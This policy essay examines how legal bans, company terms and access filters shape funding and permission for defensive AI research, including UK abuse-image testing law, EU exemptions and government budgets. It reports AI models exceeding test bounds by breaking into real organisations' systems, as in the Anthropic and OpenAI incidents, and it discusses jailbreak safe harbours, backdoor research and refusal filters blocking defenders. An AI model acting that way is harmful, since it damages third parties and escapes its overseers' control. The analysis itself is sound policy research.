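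Many offenders also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain. AISI concedes that checking a model before its release cannot fully prevent this misuse. The legal barrier certainly kept developers ignorant about their own products, but its effect on the number of images in circulation is unknown.

### Britain's testing defence

The government had partly foreseen the problem. Its Crime and Policing Bill created an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program built to generate child abuse images, but already let ministers authorise tests to investigate such programs. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a wider power to authorise tests of any technology that might produce the images, including general-purpose models. The power would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

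The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The reception was mostly favourable, though campaigners quoted in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* wanted the government to make testing mandatory for developers rather than optional.

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making and possessing abuse images, possessing extreme pornography, creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent, and possessing manuals on child abuse. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, charge testers fees to recover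 the government's costs, and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without a vote. The Home Office argued that the right testers would change over time and that a slow procedure could leave gaps.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers write the regulations that would give legal protection, and they do not appear to have made any yet. More than a year after the announcement, a developer who generates an abuse image during a test seems to be in the same legal position as before.

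Some of the delay is justified, because careless rules could do harm. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult companies, charities, police and academics about how to stop images from leaking, what testers may do, and how to protect the wellbeing of people who have to look at the results. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing new models that they have tested only indirectly.

The new offence of possessing an image generator carries up to five years in prison. It had not taken effect by late August 2026 and had no start date. The table shows who has a defence to each offence.

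| Who | Making an abuse image (already a crime) | Possessing a program built to make them (new offence) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone working to prevent, detect or investigate crime | Must prove it was necessary | Must prove that this was the purpose |
| Intelligence services | Defence for their official functions | Defence for their official functions |
| Ofcom, the online safety regulator | Defence for its online safety work | Same, including for people who assist it |
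| Developers and charities testing models | No defence of their own until ministers make regulations | No defence of their own until ministers make regulations |

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that ministers will be able to make regulations letting suitable organisations possess these programs, for example to learn what they can do and so prevent future crime. If the offence takes effect before those regulations, a charity studying an offender's image generator will have to rely on the general crime-prevention defence or find a way to do the work for Ofcom.

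Section 111 may also help evaluation more than detection. It defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. A company that generates images to train a detector has a different aim, because it already knows what the generator can do and wants to improve the detector. But the definition also covers activities "in connection with" a test, and a court might read that phrase broadly. AISI lists the reliable detection of abuse images, in both training data and model outputs, among unsolved technical problems.

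The government expects to authorise only a small number of organisations. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly confines protective work with nerve agents to approved sites. Keeping the list short makes it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher and easier for officials to notice a leak. It also favours large developers and established charities. A doctoral student with a better test might not qualify or be able to pay the fee.

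### The American position

American law is less settled. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on wholly synthetic images, reasoning that no child is harmed in making them. Congress passed narrower rules in 2003. Federal law now covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, images altered to show an identifiable child, and obscene depictions of children, including drawings. Defendants can still challenge some of these charges on constitutional grounds.

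This uncertainty is little help to a tester, who can't know before running a prompt whether the result will be obscene or whether the face will resemble a child in the training data. Federal law offers a defence to a possession charge for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That would help someone who came across an image by accident, but a systematic test might produce hundreds.

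Congress does not appear to have created an authorisation scheme like the British one. Once the regulations exist, an American developer could perhaps ask a British charity to test its model, though the charity would have to send back the results without the images.

### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts some research. Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore build an image generator purely to study it, and a company can test its own before release, without breaching the Act.

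Outside evaluators fit these exemptions less well. They usually test products already on sale, so paragraph 8 no longer applies, and the company built the product to sell, not for research, so paragraph 6 doesn't apply either. Their main protection is that the December 2026 prohibitions cover users only when their purpose is to make the forbidden material. An evaluator can say that the purpose is to assess the safeguards, but a prosecutor or regulator could answer that the test consists of deliberately trying to make the material.

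The evaluator's reading is more sensible, because a supplier's liability can depend on whether the forbidden output is reproducible, and showing that requires trying to reproduce it. If regulators treated every such attempt as a violation, they would lose much of the evidence they need to enforce the rule. But an evaluator facing large fines would want written confirmation that these attempts are allowed.

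The two new prohibitions also differ in how much testing they allow. The one on intimate images applies when an identifiable person has not consented, so a tester can use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. Children cannot give such consent. A 2011 directive requires EU countries to make it a crime to produce or possess child abuse images, and an exemption from the AI Act does not protect testers from those criminal laws. Paragraph 8 also requires testers to comply with other EU law. A developer in an EU country would therefore need a defence in national criminal law, as British developers do.

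The obstacle to tests involving abuse images comes mostly from older criminal law. The AI Act's new prohibition adds some uncertainty for outsiders, but repealing it would not make the tests legal. This makes the case weaker evidence against AI capability bans, because the law that blocks the work prohibits a kind of image, however it was made. An exemption written into a capability ban may be useless if a different law forbids the same experiment.

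### The safe-harbour proposal for independent evaluators

A company's terms of service can block safety research even when criminal law does not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) objected that the leading developers' terms prohibited much of this research. Someone who tried to make a chatbot give dangerous advice, in order to report the flaw, risked losing their account or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not punish research done in good faith under agreed rules.

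The idea came from software security, where people who look for flaws can often rely on such promises, on established ways to report what they find, and on the US Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith research. AI companies had offered some of this to people who look for security flaws, such as a bug that exposes user data, but much less to people who look for unsafe model behaviour. In July 2023 several of these companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman and colleagues thought few had kept that promise a year later.

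They asked Congress to reward people who find unsafe behaviour in AI models used by the Defense Department. They also asked for legal protection for researchers, which legislators could add to a pending bill on access to social media data. Some companies supported the idea, but several had indicated that they would not change their terms until the government forced them to.

An obvious objection is that academics were already publishing many studies of how to break AI safeguards. The memo argued that laboratories with connections to the companies did much of this work, while thousands of other researchers might not take the risk. That is plausible, and a count of papers could easily miss this kind of damage. However, the memo explains how research could be lost without estimating how many studies researchers gave up.

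The researchers had also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI safety research from a law against bypassing technical locks. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption. The office rejected the request in October 2024, largely because it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not copyright law. An exemption would still have left researchers facing other risks, including liability under the federal law against computer hacking.

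Companies have since paid for some outside testing. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 began offering rewards to selected researchers who could defeat their models' safeguards against questions about biological weapons. These programmes give testers money and permission to test, but the companies choose the testers and the subject, so the programmes are a poor substitute for a general right to investigate.

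The wider problem remained unsolved in September 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists, which had published the 2024 memo, proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. One aim was to assign auditors neutrally, so that developers could not pick their own.

### Access limits that developers set in 2026

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities after some of the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The evaluations resumed several weeks later. Anthropic described the halt in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

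For those weeks the restriction plainly kept outsiders from doing some defensive work, since they use evaluations of this kind to learn what a model could do to a hospital or a bank. But the tests had caused intrusions. The 2024 memo said that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because hostile governments would find the same flaws anyway. This was reasonable for tests that ask a chatbot forbidden questions, but it does not hold for a system that can act on the internet, where a badly isolated test can harm people who never agreed to take part. Some of the work that Anthropic's halt stopped was therefore dangerous, and stopping it was not a loss to defence.

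The pause was also short. It probably mattered most to people who needed results before a particular model release, since a few weeks is a larger share of a model's useful life than of a vaccine programme's. There is no sign that it permanently ended any evaluation project.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a more lasting restriction. The public version, released in September 2026, refuses advanced requests about computer intrusion. Defenders often need the same answers as attackers. A hospital's security team that finds a flaw in its software may want a working attack to test how urgent the flaw is and whether the repair works, but a criminal would type much the same request. A filter based only on the text cannot reliably distinguish between them.

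Through a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders and give them a version with less restrictive safeguards. This broadly resembles Britain's list of authorised testers, except that a company draws up the list. A company can add or remove a name in an afternoon, without regulations or a vote in Parliament, but it also has commercial reasons to prefer some applicants to others.

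In an October 2026 memo, the Federation of American Scientists called for independent assessment and published criteria for choosing "trusted partners" under a federal order on frontier AI. Published criteria would help here too, because a small security firm could tell in advance whether it was likely to qualify.

It is unclear how many genuine defenders the filters block. Few detailed public accounts from people who were refused seem to exist, and a defender who gets no answer can rephrase the question, use an older model or do the work by hand. These workarounds take extra time but leave no record. Useful measures would be the share of requests from verified security teams that the public version refuses and the time applicants wait for wider access. Daybreak shows that OpenAI recognises the problem, but judging how much of it the programme solves would require such figures.

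### Whether lost access drove funders away

Money was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. British developers could afford to test their image generators, and the researchers who asked for a safe harbour wanted protection from bans and lawsuits. Astra's filters affect a well-funded bank as much as a charity, at least until one of them gains wider access. If a government had responded only with larger grants, it would have paid for more of the indirect, imperfect testing that AISI described.

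Losing access could still reduce funding later. A foundation is unlikely to pay for tests that its grantee cannot lawfully run, and a university may drop a project if a company can close the accounts the project needs. There is no clear evidence that a funder has withdrawn for this reason, but this is weak reassurance because researchers who expect a refusal may never apply, and funders rarely publish the proposals they reject.

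The limited evidence points mildly against the idea that bans reduce funding. After describing how the law had blocked direct tests, AISI said it was exploring which outside research on AI-generated abuse material it could fund. This is an intention, not yet a grant, but it suggests that a public funder can respond to a stigmatised and legally difficult subject by looking for ways to fund more work on it.

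Britain may eventually provide better evidence. If legal risk has been keeping money away, spending on direct tests for abuse images should rise once ministers authorise the first testers, and by more than spending on detection work that the new defence may not cover. Fees and compliance costs would have to be counted separately, since they could raise spending without funding more tests. If testers instead run more direct tests with the same budgets, the law had been restricting how they used their money rather than reducing their funding.

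## Who pays for AI defence, and whether stigma has moved the money

Governments, charities and AI companies all pay for research on dangerous AI capabilities, but few publish figures that separate it from their other AI work. The clearest records come from two government bodies that test advanced models, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither's funding has fallen much since campaigners stepped up their calls for bans in September 2025, and the British government has promised its institute a large increase.

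### Two government budgets

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers launched in 2023 with a promise of £100 million. DSIT, the science and technology department that runs the institute, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025–26. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year for the following four years, and said in a footnote that this was enough to maintain current operations. That is a cut of 9 per cent before inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the institute's budget in 2029–30 will buy about 16 per cent less than it did in 2025–26.

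A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. If spread evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, the money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025–26.

The increase was part of a package that included more than £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK. Only some of this is defensive research on AI. The largest item, £165 million, is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, whether or not AI helped create them. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Separately,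 the government set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

American funding is much smaller and passes through more stages. The president requests an amount, Congress appropriates one, and the agency spends it. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's July 2026 article *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Members of the US House of Representatives (2026) also put the figure at $10 million in a letter asking for more money. The law allowed "up to" $10 million for the centre, out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

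For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $28 million for the centre. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, say the increase would pay for studies of Chinese models and for tests of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The administration singled out the centre for growth in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by 28 per cent, not counting projects added by individual legislators.

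Congress had not granted the increase by November. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), it had passed no regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October and had adopted a stopgap law that runs to 11 December. A separate bill to make the centre permanent would authorise $20 million a year, though appropriators would normally still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would require.

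| Body | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 2025–26 | £66m | Allocated |
| AI Security Institute | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60m a year | Planned |
| AI Security Institute | Not stated | £120m in addition | Announced October 2026 |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10m a year | Received |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10m, or $11m in NIST's budget slides | Appropriated |
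| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28m | Requested |
| CAISI | Each year under the Obernolte bill | $20m | Proposed |

None of these figures is an audited record of spending. DSIT says its plans are a guide and may not match the final accounts. The £120 million is the least certain, because a government can announce a sum covering several years and change it in a later budget.

A steady budget is also a poor measure of what a testing body achieves. The AI policy publication Transformer argues in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the White House had sidelined the American centre. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's newly chosen head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in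 recent models, and the American centre with none.

The British institute has more staff and money, which could explain some of that difference. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times that of the American centre, although £60 million against $10 million would be closer to eight times. But political interference can also weaken defensive work without any budget cut.

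### Other funders

The AI Act requires the European Union's AI Office to supervise developers of the most capable models. In 2025 the office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The office was buying defensive research because it had rules to enforce. Those rules mostly regulate the models rather than ban them, but a regulator enforcing a ban on a capability would need similar assessments.

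Defence agencies fund some of the same work under other names. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and awarded $8.5 million to the winning teams in August 2025. Attackers could use the same systems to find flaws to exploit, which DARPA treated as a reason to help defenders find them first.

Private donors fund research that most governments have been slower to support. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for roughly $40 million of technical research on AI safety. One topic was "backdoors", in which researchers train a model to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger, then check whether safety methods can find or remove the behaviour. A funder worried about being associated with dangerous models would probably have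 left this topic out.

The British institute also makes grants. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers working on problems such as AI misuse, with grants of up to £200,000. In July 2025 the institute started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with companies and charities among the contributors.

AI developers probably spend more than any of these bodies, but they rarely publish a safety budget, and their promises are hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control future AI systems. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share.

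Companies also contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is more than the government's £100 million, but the companies set the price of the credits, which may cost them much less than face value to provide. The arrangement also makes a public laboratory depend on access that the companies control.

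### What the calls for prohibition say about research

Most campaigners say little about research, and some ask governments to pay for more of it. Their proposals would threaten defensive research, even without causing stigma, if they sought to stop all contact with dangerous capabilities.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to understand. They also asked governments for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". The laboratories did not pause, so the letter cannot show how a pause affects budgets. It does show that people can campaign against a capability while supporting research on its dangers.

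The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits by the end of 2026. It did not ask for research money. But governments can verify a limit only with tests that show whether a system has crossed it, and such tests were often missing or unreliable. Experts convened by The Future Society that December recommended measures that would create work for evaluators, including independent audits before release, continuous monitoring afterwards and disclosure of large computing jobs.

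One month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Such agreement is hardly possible without safety research, so supporters of the ban have a reason to fund some, though the ban doesn't commit anyone to do so. A government content with a permanent ban might also see little value in research meant mainly to end it.

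More detailed proposals differ in how they would treat defensive research. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, license advanced development below that level, and pool research in an international laboratory. Licensing could protect defensive work but would also make it more expensive. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that would limit the computing power used in training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Researchers could still study many existing models, but they could not train a much more capable one to see how it fails. Some studies of how models learn might also be prohibited because their results would help developers too.

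The wording of the threshold matters too. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 essay, discusses proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. It argues that a law against "AI that could cause extinction" would apply only once the harm had happened. It calls on legislators to prohibit specific earlier warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or deceive people systematically, and to hold developers liable regardless of intent.

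Precise thresholds would probably increase demand for evaluations, since enforcing them would require measuring these abilities. Strict liability, which applies regardless of intent, would hinder the same research. Suppose a laboratory trains a small model to copy itself between computers so that it can test an alarm. A scientist who keeps a pathogen can cite a protective purpose under the BWC, but the laboratory's purpose would not matter under strict liability. A drafter could solve this by licensing named laboratories, much like Britain's planned list of authorised testers.

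Some campaigners oppose the research itself. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, David Janků compares building dangerous models for safety studies to gain-of-function experiments on viruses. He warns that thieves could steal such models or staff could release them by accident, and he wants governments to decide which systems are too dangerous to develop. But the risk depends on the model. A small model that misbehaves in one artificial way would be of little use to a thief, while a leading model without safeguards might be very useful. A rule that treats the two alike would stop a lot of harmless work.

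### Would a pause starve safety research?

A pause in training is a capability ban that ends after a set time or when some condition is met. Its critics argue that it would deprive safety researchers of the models they need. Anthropic made a version of this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), writing that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would struggle to solve them without such systems. Anthropic sells advanced models, so it benefits if people accept the argument, but that does not make the argument wrong.

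Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a historical version of the argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, people worried about AI safety had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and their mostly theoretical work achieved little. She regarded those years as a natural test of what a pause would do. But the field also had few researchers and little money then, either of which could explain its slow progress. During a pause today, researchers would also keep the existing models, which are far more capable than anything they had in 2019.

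Supporters of a pause can reply that access to new models is not the main constraint. Researchers still cannot explain how current models produce most of their answers, and each new model arrives before they have finished testing the last, so a pause would give them time. This reply is most convincing for a pause of a year or two. After ten years, researchers might have learned most of what they could from the old models, and the remaining dangers might appear only in systems nobody is allowed to build.

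Much of the best-paid safety work takes place inside companies that fund it from sales and investment. If investors expected no new models for years, they might withdraw money, and the companies might cut safety staff along with everyone else. When the American biological weapons programme closed, its defensive researchers were in a similar position because they lost its shared laboratories. But existing models would still earn money, and a developer that could not compete by training a larger model might compete by making its current one more reliable. Which effect would be stronger depends on how investors react, which is unknown because there has not yet been a long pause.

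A pause could also be written to protect evaluation, by banning only the training of larger models so that people could still test existing ones. A ban on running dangerous models at all would stop that testing too. Governments could pay for the research that companies dropped, as the 2023 signatories wanted, but they would have to arrange the money before the pause began, because trained staff would otherwise find other jobs.

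### Autonomous weapons as a military test

Campaigners have spent longer trying to stigmatise autonomous weapons than any other use of AI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and diplomats began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

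In November 2026, the treaty's members met in Geneva and gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude by the end of that year. About 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The Geneva talks proceed by consensus among 128 parties, so a few opponents can block a decision that most members support.

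The campaign has therefore produced wide disapproval but no ban. It is a possible test of stigma, but not of a lulling effect, because there has been no treaty to reassure governments.

Spending on defence against drones has grown for most of this period. The Pentagon planned to spend at least $404 million on counter-drone research in fiscal 2021 and at least $668 million in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. For 2026 it requested about $3.1 billion for counter-drone work, including equipment purchases as well as research. There is no sign in these figures that governments avoided the subject out of embarrassment. Drone attacks in Ukraine and the Middle East are the obvious reason for the increase.

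Counter-drone spending is an imperfect measure of defence against autonomous weapons. Most drones on recent battlefields have had a human operator, and many defences work by jamming the operator's radio link. A drone that chooses its own target may not need that link, so an army could increase its counter-drone budget several times over and remain badly prepared for autonomous attacks. Liam Hutcheson of MyDefence, which sells counter-drone equipment, welcomed £400 million for drone technology in Britain's 2026 budget but told Professional Security that the army also needed AI that can interpret signals existing detectors do not recognise. He has a commercial interest, but his technical point is reasonable.

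The stigma may also not have affected this work because the campaigners don't want to ban every autonomous weapon. According to A News, Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones targets machines, so it would probably be restricted rather than banned. Work on such guns might even benefit from a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, and a government would have to test a weapon thoroughly to show that its effects were predictable.

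Spending on such testing is harder to track because armed forces usually include it in each weapon's development costs. Pentagon policy has required realistic tests of autonomous weapons since 2012. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of all major American weapons from 94 people to 46, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. He said the cut would remove duplication and speed up weapons delivery. It may have weakened scrutiny of autonomous systems, but impatience with testing explains it better than distaste for the weapons.

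### Why the money moved

The dates do not fit the simple explanation that calls for a ban reduce public funding. DSIT published its plan to cut the British institute's budget on 30 October 2025, eight days after the statement on superintelligence and five weeks after the Global Call. But ministers had settled the department's overall budget in June, before either appeal. Over the following year, the government decided to spend more while campaigners kept pressing for bans.

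Incidents are a more likely cause of that decision. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report on the British package in The Straits Times, mentions security incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says that organisations around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government announced its package two days later, too soon for the PHP flaws to have prompted it. The earlier incidents, including an OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government website, fit the timing better.

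Obernolte explicitly linked an incident to funding when he told a US House hearing in July that the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI had just attributed to its own model, showed how urgent the American centre's work was. His view cannot explain the administration's request for $28 million, which NIST officials had already presented in June. According to Gates and Szakal, the increase was meant to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure US dominance over foreign competitors. NIST (2026) had listed similar aims for the centre in March, including secure deployment, AI adoption and competition with China.

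Both governments had already removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are some of the most heavily stigmatised uses of AI, and he cited them as reasons for having the institute. Their stigma seems to have helped officials justify defensive research on them.

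The American change had a different emphasis. The Trump administration renamed its institute in June 2025, and officials described the new name as a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The unpopular idea may have been AI safety itself, which some of the administration's supporters associated with regulation. The centre's budget stayed at $10 million, even though the 2024 election had brought in a government with different priorities. A researcher who looked only for stigma against dangerous capabilities could miss a political reaction against the people who study them.

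Lobbying and labour costs also affect the totals. techUK had asked the British government for more money for the institute and called the increase a "welcome win". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same House hearing that the American centre needed resources because experts in testing AI could easily earn more in private companies. If salaries rise faster than budgets, the centre will do less research even if its funding grows.

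None of the officials quoted on these budgets cited a ban or fear of disgrace as a reason for their decision. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem, because ministers like to explain increases, while a grant officer who quietly rejects an embarrassing proposal has no reason to say why. British ministers, for example, cited the BWC as a reason for their cut only when an opponent pressed them.

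### What a proper test would need

To find out whether a ban reduces defensive funding, researchers would need to compare that funding for a banned capability and for similar legal ones, before and after the ban. The EU's December 2026 prohibition on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images is a possible starting point, because no equivalent prohibition covers voice-cloning systems. Both imitate real people, criminals misuse both, and defenders need detectors for both.

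Let B₀ and B₁ be European spending on detecting the banned images before and after the prohibition, and let C₀ and C₁ be spending on detecting cloned voices at the same times. An estimate of the ban's effect is

(B₁ / B₀) ÷ (C₁ / C₀) − 1.

Suppose spending on image detection rises from €10 million to €13 million, while spending on voice detection rises from €10 million to €15 million. The formula gives 1.3 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or about −13 per cent. This is how far spending on image detection would fall short of what it would have been had it grown as fast as spending on voice detection. In a field growing as fast as AI, a ban could reduce funding in this way without any budget falling.

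The answer depends on which legal capabilities are used for comparison. For example, a large voice fraud in 2027 would raise spending on voice detection and make the ban look harmful. Researchers should therefore choose several legal capabilities in advance and record major incidents for each. They also need spending figures from before legislators announced the ban, because funders may change their plans while a law is under discussion. Anticipation of the chemical weapons treaty makes spending in the 1970s and 1990s hard to interpret.

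One banned capability would still prove little. A common check treats each legal capability in turn as if it were the banned one, to see how often chance produces an equally large gap. With one banned capability and nine legal ones, the lowest probability this check can give is one in ten. Reaching the usual standard of one in twenty would take at least 19 legal comparisons, or several bans that begin at different times.

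Funders would have to publish more than they do now, including how much money they announced, awarded and paid for each capability, with defensive work listed separately from other AI research. Condition 11 of the Senate's consent to the CWC required a similar breakdown for chemical and biological defence. Records of rejected and withdrawn applications would help researchers detect stigma, which final budgets don't show. To learn whether defence suffered, researchers would also need the number and cost of tests and regular measurements of performance, such as the share of new fake images that the best detectors recognise.

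Surveying officials who handle defensive budgets before and after a ban could help separate the possible causes. If the ban lulls them, their estimates of the likelihood of an attack should fall more than the evidence on the threat justifies. Stigma should instead make them reluctant to fund the work even if they still think an attack is likely.

A funder could test for stigma without waiting for a ban. It could write two versions of each of several fictional proposals, with the same cost, methods and expected benefit, except that in one version the researchers would have to produce a dangerous output to test their defence. If the funder randomly assigned the versions to reviewers, a consistent difference in scores would measure how much the dangerous output counts against a proposal. The reviewers would have to agree beforehand to take part in some kind of experiment, and some might guess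 its purpose. Some might also mark a proposal down because they thought the work unsafe, which is a legitimate reason, so the funder would need to ask separately about safety and reputation.
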